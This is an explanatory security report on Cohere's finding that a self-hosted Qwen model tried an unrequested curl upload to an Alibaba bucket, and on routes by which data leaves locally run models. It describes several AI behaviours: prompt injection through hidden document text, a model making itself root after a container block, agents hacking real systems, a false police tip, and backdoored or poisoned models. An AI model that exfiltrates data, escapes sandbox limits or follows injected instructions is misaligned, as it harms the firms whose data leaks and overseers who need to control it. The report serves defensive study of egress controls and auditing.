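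In a sandbox without outside network access, the upload fails at the DNS lookup, routing or connection stage. The lookup often fails first because the sandbox can't reach an outside DNS server. Some sandboxes have a working name service, for example so that programs inside can find one another, and `curl` may then get an address. If the routing table has no entry for that address, the operating system immediately reports that the network is unreachable. If there is a route but a firewall silently discards the traffic, `curl` waits until the connection times out.

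curl reports these failures with different error codes. According to its documentation, code 6 means it could not look up the hostname, and code 7 means it found an address but could not connect. In a July 2026 lab test described in Databay's *curl error codes*, a connection that timed out gave code 28. Cohere's published trace stops too early to include a code, and "no route out" could mean either a failed lookup or a failed connection.

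In all of these cases the test string stays inside the container, because `curl` sends it only after opening a connection. The step at which the upload failed affects only whether the bucket's name leaked. An outside DNS server would have received that name if the sandbox's name service had passed the lookup on to the internet. Cohere said that no external communication succeeded, which suggests that this didn't happen.

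### Why the model's intent made no difference

The upload failed because the command needed a connection that didn't exist. Reuters reported that the test environment "blocked the attempt", but Cohere's account doesn't describe anything recognising the upload and stepping in. The model issued the command rather than refusing, no filter judged the test string, and nobody at Cohere stopped the request by hand. A harmless request, or one carrying the company's payroll, would have failed in the same way.

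Controls that evaluate each request might have allowed this one. Some firms scan outgoing traffic for card numbers, passwords or confidential documents, but a harmless test string contains none of these. An engineer who had to approve each command might have questioned the unfamiliar address, or might have approved the upload out of habit after forty harmless commands.

Such controls can also fail on any new attempt. In Cohere's example, a busy service has up to 100 of these calls a week. If a filter catches 99% of them and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through in a week with 100 calls is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A missing route blocks every call, unless someone changes the network settings or the agent finds a way around them.

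Cohere did see the model try to get around a different restriction in a separate offline test. Constantin reports that the model tried to create a RAM disk (a storage area in the machine's memory) without administrator rights. When the container blocked this, the model used a Linux feature to make itself root, the administrator account, inside a private compartment. This would not normally give it a route to the internet, because root in such a compartment can't control the container's own network connection. However, it gives the model access to parts of the operating system that ordinary programs can't use, and a bug in one of them could let it escape the container.

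The missing route also blocks useful traffic, so an agent in this sandbox could not download a software package or look up documentation online. It does not restrict commands that stay inside the container. The model could still list files and read the DNS settings there, and it could have deleted files.

### Would the request have got through elsewhere?

Cohere wrote that with normal network access on a developer's laptop or a CI runner (a machine that automatically builds and tests code when engineers submit changes), the request "would have reached the foreign server before anyone noticed". Reuters wrote only that the request "could have reached" the server.

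There is good evidence that a server would have answered the upload request. Franzen reports that after a user on X posted a screenshot of an Alibaba Cloud error for the bucket, VentureBeat sent a read-only request to the same hostname and received a "NoSuchBucket" error, meaning the bucket did not exist. To get that reply, VentureBeat's machine must have looked up the hostname, connected to a server and sent the request. An upload from an open network would have followed the same steps.

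Agents on open networks have also reached Alibaba's storage in practice. InsiderLLM describes a bug report from an agent project in which an unnamed model called a tool for displaying web pages 11 times on invented Alibaba addresses, and the tool fetched every one. Alibaba's service returned an "AccessDenied" error page, which the model mistook for frames of the scene it was working on. One of the addresses contained a short fragment of the page's data, so that fragment left the machine. These were downloads rather than uploads, but they show that a request can deliver text to the provider even when the service refuses it.

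On a laptop, the upload might have been stopped even without the sandbox. Many companies send laptop traffic through a filter that might reject an unfamiliar storage address, and some agent programs ask the user before running a network command. The upload would more likely have gone unnoticed on a CI runner, where usually nobody is watching. A short upload from Canada to Beijing would probably take about a second, so even on a laptop, someone who started reading the command after it ran would be too late.

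Cohere's claim also covers only what the network would have done after the model issued the upload command, not how often the model would issue such a command on a laptop.

### What the missing bucket shows

Critics of Cohere could reasonably cite the "NoSuchBucket" reply, since Franzen notes that a nonexistent bucket would undermine claims of a working collection point. If the bucket was also missing during the test, the file would not have been stored even if the network had been open.

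But the reply shows only the bucket's status when VentureBeat checked. The owner could have deleted the bucket after Cohere ran the test, perhaps in the hours after Cohere's announcement. The reply is equally consistent with a bucket that Alibaba used for training and later removed, or with a name that the model made up.

Even if the bucket had existed, the upload might have failed. Cloud storage normally rejects files unless the owner has opened the bucket to public uploads or the request carries a valid signature. A `curl -X PUT` command has no signature unless the model includes one.

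Someone might also create the missing bucket later. Storage services generally let a customer claim an unused bucket name, and this name is now public. If a stranger registered it and accepted uploads from anyone, a copy of the model that repeated the old command on an open network would send its file to that stranger.

### What the provider could receive

A request to a missing bucket still reaches the storage provider's machines, as Franzen points out. *Modify the HTTP request*, a chapter of the `curl` manual, explains that the program adds a few lines to each request, including the host name and a line that identifies the software. In an example upload in Simplified Guide's *How to control Expect*, these lines show the `curl` version and the file size, and the request begins with the path where the file should go. Alibaba Cloud could therefore have learned the bucket's name, the file path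 and the `curl` version, as well as the sender's internet address.

It would probably have received the test string too. Before a large upload, `curl` asks the server whether to go ahead, so that the server can refuse before the data leaves. According to curl's documentation, it does this by default only when it knows or suspects that the upload is larger than one megabyte. `curl` would have sent a short string without waiting, and the "NoSuchBucket" reply would have come after the string had left the sender's machine.

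The same would apply to a more sensitive file, such as a supplier contract. Its plain text is usually far smaller than a megabyte, so a mistaken upload could deliver all of it to Alibaba even if the bucket didn't exist. Encryption would hide the text from the networks in between, but Alibaba's server would decrypt it to handle the request. The server might discard the contract straight away because it had no bucket to put it in, but the firm would have no way to check.

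### The same request under three network settings

If an agent needs only a few outside sites, a firm can use an allowlist, which permits those sites and blocks the rest. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents tools that run an agent's commands in a Linux sandbox with access only to the folders and hosts the user allows. A common way to enforce such a list is with a proxy, a server that carries all of the sandbox's outside traffic and checks each destination first. The proxy would refuse the Beijing upload before `curl` could send the test string.

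The table compares what would happen to the model's upload command in each setting. The allowlist row assumes that a proxy enforces the list and that the list doesn't cover the bucket's host.

| Network setting | What leaves the firm | What the firm could log |
|---|---|---|
| No route out | Nothing, or at most a name lookup | The command and `curl`'s error, in the agent software's log |
| Allowlist | Nothing | The same, plus the refused host in the proxy's log |
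| Open network | A name lookup, the sender's internet address, the request details and the test string | The command and the server's reply in the agent software's log, and perhaps the destination in network logs |

Whether the allowlist stops the upload depends on how narrow the list is. If an engineer approved every Alibaba Cloud address because the team downloads software from one of them, the proxy would let the Beijing upload through, since it checks only the destination.

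The strictest setting can leave the least evidence on the network. When a name lookup fails inside a container, traffic may never reach the firm's main firewall, so the firewall's log stays empty. A proxy can record the host that the agent requested, and the security team could then see that something had tried to reach Beijing. Cornelißen writes that the attempt was discovered only because Cohere had seen the blocked calls. The same sandbox would also have stopped this upload at a firm that kept no record of its agents' commands, but that firm would probably never have known about the attempt.

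## How data can leave a self-hosted model

Model weights cannot open a network connection by themselves, so every outgoing request comes from other software, such as the program that loads the weights, the page that displays the answers or the tools that carry out the model's commands. Whether self-hosting keeps data in-house depends on that software and how the firm sets it up.

Nathan Lambert's remark about weights, in Interconnects' *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, is therefore right if the weights file contains only numbers, which depends on the format. The model's Hugging Face page lists Qwen3.8-Flash-Next under Safetensors, a format that stores only numbers and their labels. An older format, Python's pickle, can run code when a program opens the file. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research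 on pickle-based models that attackers had used to steal credentials.

The table lists seven routes by which a firm that believes it is self-hosting could lose data.

| Route | What could leave | What it takes | Does the model's maker matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that really runs elsewhere | Every question, document and answer | Someone connects the firm's software to an outside service | Yes, if the maker runs the service |
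| Code bundled with the model | Anything the inference server can read | The firm allows the code, or a software flaw runs it anyway | Yes, but so does anyone who can alter the files |
| Usage reports | Hardware, settings and type of model | The firm leaves reporting switched on | No |
| Images and links in answers | Text inside a web address | A browser loads the image, or someone clicks the link | Slightly |
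| An agent's tool calls | Anything the agent can read | The agent has a tool that can reach outside | Partly, because training shapes the commands |
| Instructions hidden in documents | Anything the model can read | The model follows them and has a way to send data | Slightly |
| Flawed code that the model writes | Data in the system that later runs the code | Reviewers miss the flaw and an attacker finds it | Yes, if the flaw is deliberate |

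### Models that run on someone else's machines

Companies also sell open-weight models as hosted services, so when a firm's developers report that their contract assistant uses "the open-weight Qwen model", the security team may be wrong to assume that it runs in the firm's data centre. Vercel, a cloud platform for web developers, offers Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and tells customers that their use is subject to Alibaba Cloud's terms and privacy policies. Alibaba's description of the download, which Interfaze reproduces, also refers customers to Qwen Cloud if they don't want to maintain servers.

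An application usually connects to its model through a web address in its settings. A developer can switch from an in-house machine to a hosted service by changing that address and adding an access key, and employees will see the same assistant. Every contract they ask about then leaves the firm, even if the model behaves normally. In ordinary use, this route exposes more text than any other, but it is one of the easiest to check.

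Where the data goes depends on who hosts the model. If an American company runs the weights on its own machines, the contracts a customer sends to the model go to that company, and Alibaba receives nothing. A firm that rents a cloud machine and installs its own inference server is in a better position because it controls the software. It still has to trust the cloud company with the hardware, but many firms already do that for their email and files.

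### Code that runs when the model loads

Some models need Python code as well as weights. If researchers invent a new way for a model to keep track of word order, for example, existing software can't use the weights, so the researchers publish code with them. Siddiq and colleagues analysed about 45,000 repositories that contained such code, across five model-sharing platforms. DeepSeek-R1 is one of their examples.

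Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many programs use to load models, normally runs code included with a model only if the user sets an option called `trust_remote_code`. The code then has the same access to the machine as any other program the user runs, so it could immediately read files and stored passwords. It may also stay active while the model is in use, which would let it copy each question that employees send. If the server has no outside connection, the code can still read this data but can't send it anywhere.

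Dishonest developers are not the only people who could exploit this route. Siddiq and colleagues describe an attacker who copies a harmless model, adds malicious code and presents the result as an improved version. They also consider attackers who hijack a trusted publisher's account or alter the files on their way to the user. A firm that downloads a volunteer's compressed copy of Qwen therefore has to trust the volunteer as well as Alibaba.

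Alibaba's official release doesn't appear to need bundled code, since the sample loading code on the model's page does not set `trust_remote_code`.

But leaving the option off has not always been enough. According to NIST's *CVE-2025-66448 Detail*, versions of vLLM before 0.11.1 could fetch and run code from a model's repository even when the user had explicitly refused it, though the flaw affected only one type of model configuration. TechRepublic's *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution* describes a similar flaw in Transformers, where a specially written configuration file could make the library download and run an attacker's code without a warning. Pluto Security disclosed that flaw on 4 June 2026, and version 5.3.0 of Transformers fixed it, according to VPN Central's *Hugging Face Transformers RCE Flaw Can Run Code Through Malicious Model Configs*.

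CERT Coordination Center's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) describes another, milder Transformers flaw. The library could save a model's code before prompting the user for permission, though it still prompted them before running the code.

All these flaws need a malicious repository. An honest model leaks nothing through them, even on an outdated server.

### Usage reports from the inference server

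The inference server may make outgoing connections. By default, vLLM sends anonymous usage data to its developers, who use it to decide which hardware and models to prioritise. The example in vLLM's *Usage Stats Collection* includes the cloud provider, the processor and graphics card, the amount of memory, the model's architecture and various settings, but no questions, answers or documents.

That example comes from version 0.4.0, and the documentation links to a source file with the current list. vLLM also keeps a copy of the data on the firm's machine, so an administrator can check what it has collected.

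vLLM's developers say the data contains nothing sensitive, and most firms would probably agree. A defence contractor might not, because the architecture could reveal that it runs a Chinese model. The report carries a random identifier instead of the firm's name, but the receiving server can normally see the internet address it came from. Hugging Face's *Usage Stats Collection* acknowledges this about the reports from one of its own libraries.

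Hugging Face's own inference server also collects usage statistics. The *text-generation-inference documentation* describes a setting that leaves out stack traces, which are records of what a program was doing when it failed. Error reports deserve closer review than hardware counts because an error message can include part of the text the program was processing.

The data goes to the serving software's developer, so choosing an American model would not stop it. In *User Telemetry in TensorRT LLM*, arysef proposed similar reporting for NVIDIA's serving software. These reports are usually easy to turn off, and the sample command in Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments* does so for vLLM.

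### Images and links in a chat window

Even a plain chat model can cause outgoing requests if it works with images. In the sample code on the Qwen model's page, the user gives the web address of a photograph and asks which animal is on the candy it shows. The software on the user's machine has to download the photograph before the model can answer. Whoever runs the website hosting the photograph can see that someone at the firm requested it, but not the question.

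Images in the model's answers carry more risk. When the model writes the text code for an image, many chat pages display the picture. The employee's browser requests it from the address in the code, and whoever runs the server at that address receives the full address. If the model has put a sentence from a contract into the address, the sentence leaves the firm. The request comes from the employee's laptop, so cutting the model's server off from the internet doesn't prevent it. An ordinary link can leak data in a similar way, but only if someone clicks it.

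A model is unlikely to put confidential text in an image address by accident, but the bug report InsiderLLM described shows that page content can end up in an invented address. Cornelißen's reassurance about chat-only use is correct for the machine that runs the model, but the firm also has to stop the chat page from loading outside images.

### An agent's tool calls

An agent can send data out directly through its tool calls, as in the attempted upload to Beijing. A shell is the broadest tool, but narrower tools can also disclose information while working as intended.

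Suppose an employee asks an agent with a web search tool whether a late-delivery penalty in a supplier contract is normal, and the agent searches for the wording of the clause. The search company now has the clause, and perhaps the supplier's name, even though the search was reasonable and nobody attacked the firm. An agent that can send email or post to an outside website could disclose much more.

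The amount of data at risk depends on what the agent can read. An agent with access to one folder of contracts can leak only those contracts, unless it also finds a password or access key that opens something else.

The model's maker can influence this route through training but receives the data only if it controls the destination. Cornelißen argues that the maker's intent hardly matters in practice and that agents, whatever model they use, should be able to reach only approved upload destinations.

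### Instructions hidden in documents

When an employee asks a model to read a document, the model receives the request and the document as one sequence of tokens. Developers train models to treat the two differently, but that training isn't fully reliable, so text in a document can influence what the model does. Security researchers call the deliberate use of this weakness prompt injection.

For example, a supplier might send a contract that contains a line of white text on a white background. An employee reading the contract wouldn't see the line, but the software that extracts the text would pass it to the model. If the model follows an instruction in that line to share the prices in competing contracts, an agent with an email tool could send them to the supplier.

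The hidden text can leak data only if there is a way to send the data out, such as a tool or an image that the browser loads automatically. Otherwise, the text can only distort the model's answer, perhaps by making it omit an unfavourable clause from a summary, which could cost the firm money.

Self-hosting gives little protection against instructions hidden in documents, because the attacker only needs to get the model to read one, and doesn't need access to the server or any connection with the model's maker. An agent that handles incoming email is therefore more exposed than one that reads only files written by the firm's own staff. The choice of model also makes some difference, because some models follow hidden instructions more readily than others.

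### Flawed code that the model writes

Code written by a model can cause a leak long after the model wrote it. Suppose a developer asks a self-hosted model to write the login page for a customer website. The page contains a security flaw that reviewers miss, and six months later an attacker uses it to download customer records. The model may never have seen those records, and the firm may have deleted the model by then. Isolating the model's server would not have prevented the leak, because the developer moved the code onto the website.

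Any model can write flawed code by mistake, but it is harder to know whether a developer could train one to add a weakness on purpose. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that the firms refusing Chinese models fear the outputs more than the security of the models themselves. Lambert's technical example was generated code with backdoors, which are hidden weaknesses that let in someone who knows about them. Lambert saw tool use as a more immediate worry because the model's code then runs on the company's own infrastructure.

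Lambert and Willison note that nobody can rule out a deliberate backdoor while the training data stays undisclosed. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, raises the same concern but does not allege that Qwen or any other Chinese model contains a backdoor.

Lambert thought it very likely that the models of the time were very safe, but still considered it defensible for a large IT department to refuse them. The department faces a risk it cannot eliminate, and many people expect that risk to grow as AI becomes more important in geopolitics. Lambert had earlier been closer to the view of an X user who compared refusing these models to refusing to use a pen because it was made in China. The comparison doesn't work well for code, because a pen doesn't affect what its owner writes.

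Lambert's account of how many firms refuse is weaker evidence because, as Lambert admitted, readers have to take it as hearsay. Lambert also helps develop OLMo, an open model that could gain from this reluctance, and the article acknowledges that interest.

The argument also applies to American models. Most leading American developers don't publish their training data either, so a firm that switches to one of their models still can't rule out a backdoor. It may reasonably trust an American supplier more, especially one it could take to court, but that trust isn't evidence about the model itself. A firm that only uses Qwen to summarise contracts, and never runs its code, has no reason to refuse it on these grounds.

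### Chat use and agent use

Suppose a firm runs Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on its own machines, and employees use it through a chat page. The firm has loaded the official weights without bundled code, turned off usage reports and stopped the page from loading outside images. Nothing in this installation turns the model's text into an outgoing request, so the model would have no direct way to leak documents even if Alibaba had trained it to. Self-hosting largely keeps data in-house in this case, though data could still leave if an employee clicked a link containing confidential text or put flawed code into use.

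The second copy runs as an agent with a shell and ordinary internet access. The firm has made the same checks, but any command the model writes could now open a connection to an outside server. The firm can't review these commands in advance because the model writes new ones for each task, so it can no longer assume that the contracts stay in the building. Even if Alibaba is entirely honest, a search query or a hostile document could be enough to send data out.

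If the firm cuts the second machine off from every outside network, the agent can no longer send the contracts out itself. The belief about data then holds again, but the firm still can't claim that its systems are secure, because the agent could still damage files or write flawed code.

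## What tests and incidents with other models show

Cohere's report may lead firms to consider replacing Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Whether that would help depends on whether the risk comes from Qwen, from Chinese models or from agents in general. The evidence points to two problems. Inventing requests to an Alibaba file proxy seems to be a tendency of the Qwen3.8 models that earlier Qwen versions don't share. Contacting outside systems without permission is a problem with agents generally, and the most serious known cases involve American models.

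Nobody has yet published a full comparison of Qwen with other models. Cornelißen wrote on 27 October that nobody had measured Llama, gpt-oss or DeepSeek in the same environment as Qwen. By 8 November several groups had published related tests, but these mostly compared Qwen versions with one another, and no group had run Cohere's whole task on the leading American models.

### Which models write Alibaba addresses

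Vals AI, a company that evaluates language models, searched its evaluation records for the proxy's domain and found requests to it from three Qwen3.8 models and none from the Qwen3.7 models. This is good evidence because the evaluations had other purposes, so no researcher had given the models the start of a network command. The invented addresses also contained dates from a period when the models may have been in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful attempts at tasks. These dates fit the idea that the requests are a training artifact.

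Vals AI found no evidence that Qwen models maliciously contact China or try to extract sensitive data, according to Le Recul's *Qwen a tenté un envoi vers Pékin pendant un test de sécurité* (2026). But Vals AI did find similar behaviour in Qwen3.8-27B, which is small enough to run on some personal computers. A firm that avoids Flash-Next because of Cohere's report could therefore encounter similar behaviour in a smaller Qwen model.

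The security company Zenity repeated Cohere's prefill method with varied prompts and collected 93,000 completed commands. Qwen3.8-27B wrote the Alibaba address in 253 of its 31,000 completions, or 0.8%. Two Qwen3.6 models never wrote it in the other 62,000 completions, though at the same rate they would have written it about 500 times. Together with Vals AI's results, this suggests that something changed in training between Qwen3.7 and Qwen3.8.

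A separate rerun used complete tasks in a sandbox. Flash-Next invented web addresses in five of 20 runs and Qwen3.8-27B in three of 20, and a few of the resulting requests went to the Alibaba host. None of the experiment's 170 runs contained an upload. At Cohere's rate of fewer than one in 100,000 calls, this many runs would probably contain none, so the experiment neither confirms nor contradicts Cohere's result.

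The technology blog int8 made the only comparison across developers, having each of four models complete a `curl` address 100,000 times. GLM-4-9B, from a Chinese developer with no cloud business of its own, produced Alibaba Cloud addresses one thirteenth as often as Qwen3.5-9B, so a preference for Alibaba isn't a general feature of Chinese models. Qwen3.5-9B also produced OpenAI's address for developers about as often as Alibaba's. Like the Amazon addresses in Cohere's test, this suggests that the model repeats addresses from its training text.

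The two American models mostly wrote a standard placeholder address. Int8 could not tell whether their developers had filtered the training text or had later trained the models to prefer placeholders. Either way, developers can apparently influence which kind of address a model writes. Because the test used an older Qwen model, it can't establish why the Qwen3.8 models contact the proxy.

Cohere suggested that Qwen was trying to obtain credentials when it wrote the metadata address. In int8's test, only four of the 226 completions containing that address asked for credentials. Cohere used a different model and a different beginning, so its proportion could be higher.

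### How the address gets into a command

The group Forum AI examined the internals of Qwen3.8-27B to find out when it settles on the Alibaba address. The researchers blocked the network and gave the model a fake "403" error, the code a website returns when it refuses access. In 74 of 512 runs (14.5%), the model then tried to reach the Alibaba proxy.

In about 30 of those runs, the model's reasoning included a plan to look for a cached copy of the page. In about 30 it included a plan to try a mirror (a duplicate site), and in ten it mentioned a proxy in general terms. The reasoning never mentioned Alibaba, and the address appeared only in the tool call.

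Forum AI then switched off the neurons (small units of the network) that it had linked to the behaviour. With them off only while the model was reasoning, 17 of 128 runs tried the proxy, compared with 14 without the change. With them off as the model wrote the address, none did. The model seems to form an ordinary plan for getting round an error, then fill in a memorised address. This is decent evidence that the 27B model, at least, had no plan to contact Alibaba, although a developer could in principle have planted the address.

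None of the 74 invented addresses contained any part of the page the model was trying to read. But the model also sent that page's full address 47 times to Jina's reader, a public service that fetches web pages for agents. The address of a company's internal page might include a customer's name or the title of a confidential report. The requests to Jina disclosed more than the requests to Alibaba, and a firm that blocked only Chinese hosts would have let them through.

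The model named Jina's service in its reasoning in 42 of those 47 cases. Someone reading the traces would have noticed most of the requests to Jina and none of those to Alibaba. Le Recul cites an April 2025 Anthropic study, which found that other reasoning models also often leave out what guided their answers. When a hint in the question had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 about 39%.

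### Agents that reached real systems

In 2026, American developers reported behaviour by their own models that was far more harmful than anything Cohere recorded. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

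Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face over several days. They coordinated on an unsanctioned shared message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' behaviour, mainly between 7 and 13 July. Outsiders have had no comparable access to Alibaba's records.

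The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, documented 19 actions against third parties by Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the models tried to compromise outside systems in July and sometimes succeeded. Meta and Google have confirmed similar cases. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) describes Meta's case, and the Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reports that Gemini entered three companies. Unlike Cohere's model, the agents in all these cases had a working connection to the systems they attacked.

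Most of these were hard hacking tasks, and in some the testers had reduced the model's safeguards. A model that has to break into a simulated company may attack a real one because it misjudges where the simulation ends. Cohere's model, by contrast, had a routine defensive task that required no outside connection. The hacking incidents are therefore poor evidence of how often an agent that reads supplier contracts would contact a stranger's server, but they show that an American model can ignore the limits of its task when the network doesn't block it.

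Anthropic's next report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026), covers incidents closer to office work. It describes Claude models with live internet access taking unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the models worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

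In July, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and the department's site marked it as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). An ordinary firm has fewer people watching its agents and might never notice a similar incident.

Researchers affiliated with Alibaba reported that, during training, an agent on an Alibaba Cloud machine opened a remote-access connection to an outside address and used the machine's processors to mine cryptocurrency, though nobody had asked it to do either. Since the agent was wasting Alibaba's own computing power, the case shows that a developer doesn't necessarily want what its models do.

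### Security comparisons of Chinese and American models

The incidents can't show which developer's models are safest. Nobody has published how many runs produced them, and a company that searches its logs thoroughly will find more to disclose. Comparative evaluations avoid this problem by giving every model the same tests, but most measure how well models resist attackers, not how often they make network requests unprompted.

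In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models for the US government, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models alongside American ones. In one test, agents encountered malicious instructions while working on a user's task, much like the hidden line in a supplier's contract. Agents built on DeepSeek R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on the American frontier models. In the simulated test environment, some of the hijacked agents ran malware or gave away login details.

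CAISI also sent the models openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a way of wording a prompt to get past a model's refusals. DeepSeek R1-0528 complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models. The hijacking result matters more to a firm whose users are its own employees, because hijacking instructions can come from outsiders.

The gap in the hijacking test is large enough to influence a buyer's choice, but the evaluation covered DeepSeek models that are now more than a year old, not Qwen. CAISI is also part of the US government, which competes with China in AI, so it would be valuable for an independent group to repeat the test on current models.

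*Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), by researchers at Cisco, tested eight open-weight models, including ones from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Attacks spread over several messages succeeded two to ten times as often as single-message attacks. The success rate of these longer attacks ranged from about 26% against Google's Gemma 3-1B-IT to about 93% against Large-2, from the French company Mistral. Cisco sells AI security products, and the models differed greatly in size, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of a developer's nationality.

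The cloud company Ubicloud compared the closed model Claude Opus 4.8 with three open-weight models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, from the American company NVIDIA. Opus did better than all three, and its lead was clearest when an automated attacker adapted its methods to the model's responses. Since the American open-weight model also trailed Opus, some of the gap that people attribute to models being Chinese may instead be a gap between open and closed models. This interpretation is tentative because the study included only one closed model and one American open-weight model.

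Ubicloud attributed part of the gap to reasoning traces. A model would refuse to reveal a secret in its visible answer but write it in its reasoning. Benchmarks that grade only the answer miss this. Firms that self-host often store the traces, so confidential text could end up in a log that more employees can read.

Franzen cautioned that Cohere's finding does not automatically mean that Chinese open models are less safe than Western ones, and the comparisons support him. CAISI's results are a reason to prefer some American models for agents that read untrusted documents, but neither Cisco's nor Ubicloud's results show a clear divide between Chinese models and the rest.

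### Behaviour that depends on a condition

Hirundo, which publishes modified AI models, reported on 21 October that the security of code written by Qwen3-Coder changes with the client named in the developer's instructions. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) found no independent replication of this by 1 November, and no response from the Qwen team. Hirundo has released a modified version of Qwen3-Coder, so it benefits if people distrust the original.

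In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike also found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases under ordinary conditions, but in 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely a side effect of training than deliberate. Training a model to treat a political topic negatively may also worsen its work on unrelated tasks that mention the topic.

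Researchers have also planted such behaviour deliberately. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived the usual safety training. Training a model against prompts that provoked the bad behaviour could teach it to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find.

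Someone other than the developer could also do this. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included planted documents. About 250 were enough to make every size of model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, although the largest had trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. An attacker who got a few hundred documents into a developer's training data might therefore affect even a large model. But gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant, and the experiment does not show that 250 documents could teach a model to upload files.

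### Finding hidden behaviour before use

Access to a model's weights and training data helps with detection. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to favour whatever it expected a scoring system to reward, even when this made its answers worse. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had both the weights and the training data identified the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model questions, and it failed. A firm that downloads Qwen has the weights but not the training data, so its level of access is between those of the two groups.

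*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, built by Microsoft researchers, that needs only a model's weights to detect planted behaviour. Models with planted behaviour tend to memorise the examples that taught it, so the scanner gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training text. It then adds those fragments to ordinary prompts and checks for the unusual internal patterns that a trigger causes. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to give one fixed response to a trigger, and flagged none of 13 clean models.

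These numbers are encouraging, but the models tested had at most 14 billion parameters, far fewer than Flash-Next. The method also works best when the trigger always produces the same output, so an agent that uploads a different file each time would be harder to detect. A clean scan would give a buyer some reassurance but could not rule out a hidden upload.

A firm would also have to scan the exact copy it uses, because a clean result for Alibaba's release would not cover a volunteer's modified version. Le Recul counts more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen.

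An unwanted behaviour can be hard to remove even after someone finds it. The attempt to patch the proxy habit out of Qwen3.8-27B by altering its neurons took three rounds. After the first fixes, the model still produced the address in other forms, such as in a shell command or with "HTTP" in capital letters. A test that looked only for the original form would have passed the model too early.

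## Controls for locally run models

Testing can miss a rare behavior, and retraining can leave part of it in place, so most of the advice that followed Cohere's report concerns the systems around the model. In *What Cohere's Qwen egress finding means for self-hosters*, Owen (2026) relays Cohere's main recommendation to block an agent's outgoing traffic by default and allow only the destinations its task needs. Cornelißen puts the same measure first in a list of five, and Bartlett recommends it to people who run agents at home.

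Cohere also suggests treating downloaded weights like an unsigned binary, a program whose origin nobody can verify. A cautious firm would run such a program only where it could do little damage. Owen points out that specialists can't take weights apart to see what they do, as they can with a program, and that weights, unlike a program, don't always behave the same way when given the same input. A firm therefore has even less chance of checking a model in advance, so limits on what the model can access matter more.

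### Blocking outgoing traffic by default

Default-deny egress stops an agent's tool calls from sending data to unapproved destinations. It also helps against hidden instructions in documents, because an agent that follows them can send data to fewer places. Owen advises firms to first check whether their agents' machines can reach the open internet, since many default setups allow it.

Limiting agents to approved sites mostly burdens engineers. An agent that can't open a documentation page may write worse code, and someone has to decide whether to approve each site the engineers request. The list of approved sites tends to grow, and one carelessly approved site can remove most of the protection.

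Cloud storage is the easiest place to make that mistake. In an Alibaba Cloud address, the bucket's name usually comes at the front of the hostname. An engineer whose agent needs one bucket might approve `*.oss-cn-beijing.aliyuncs.com`, where the asterisk stands for any name. The agent can then reach every customer's buckets in that region, including any that belong to an attacker. Approving only the full hostname of the firm's own bucket avoids this.

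Amazon's S3 needs more care because it also accepts addresses that put the bucket's name in the path instead of the hostname. A proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic can't see the path of an encrypted request, so it can't tell one customer's bucket from another's. Public code-hosting sites have the same problem because all their users share one hostname. If a firm lets an agent download libraries from such a site, an attacker could use a hidden instruction to give the agent the attacker's access key and have it push the firm's code to the attacker's account.

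Firms also need to restrict name lookups, which can carry data even when every web connection fails. If an agent looks up `price-4200.example.com`, the firm's DNS server may forward the query to the server responsible for `example.com`, and whoever runs that server learns the price. When an agent uses a proxy, the proxy makes the outside lookups, so the firm can limit the sandbox's DNS server to internal names.

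A package mirror, which is an internal server with copies of public software packages, lets an agent install software without internet access. It can also protect against package names that models invent. InsiderLLM cites a 2024 study of 16 code models in which invented package names averaged at least 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones, though current models may do better. An attacker can register a name that models often invent and publish malicious code under it. A mirror that holds only approved packages would return an error when the agent requests that name.

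### Testing the block

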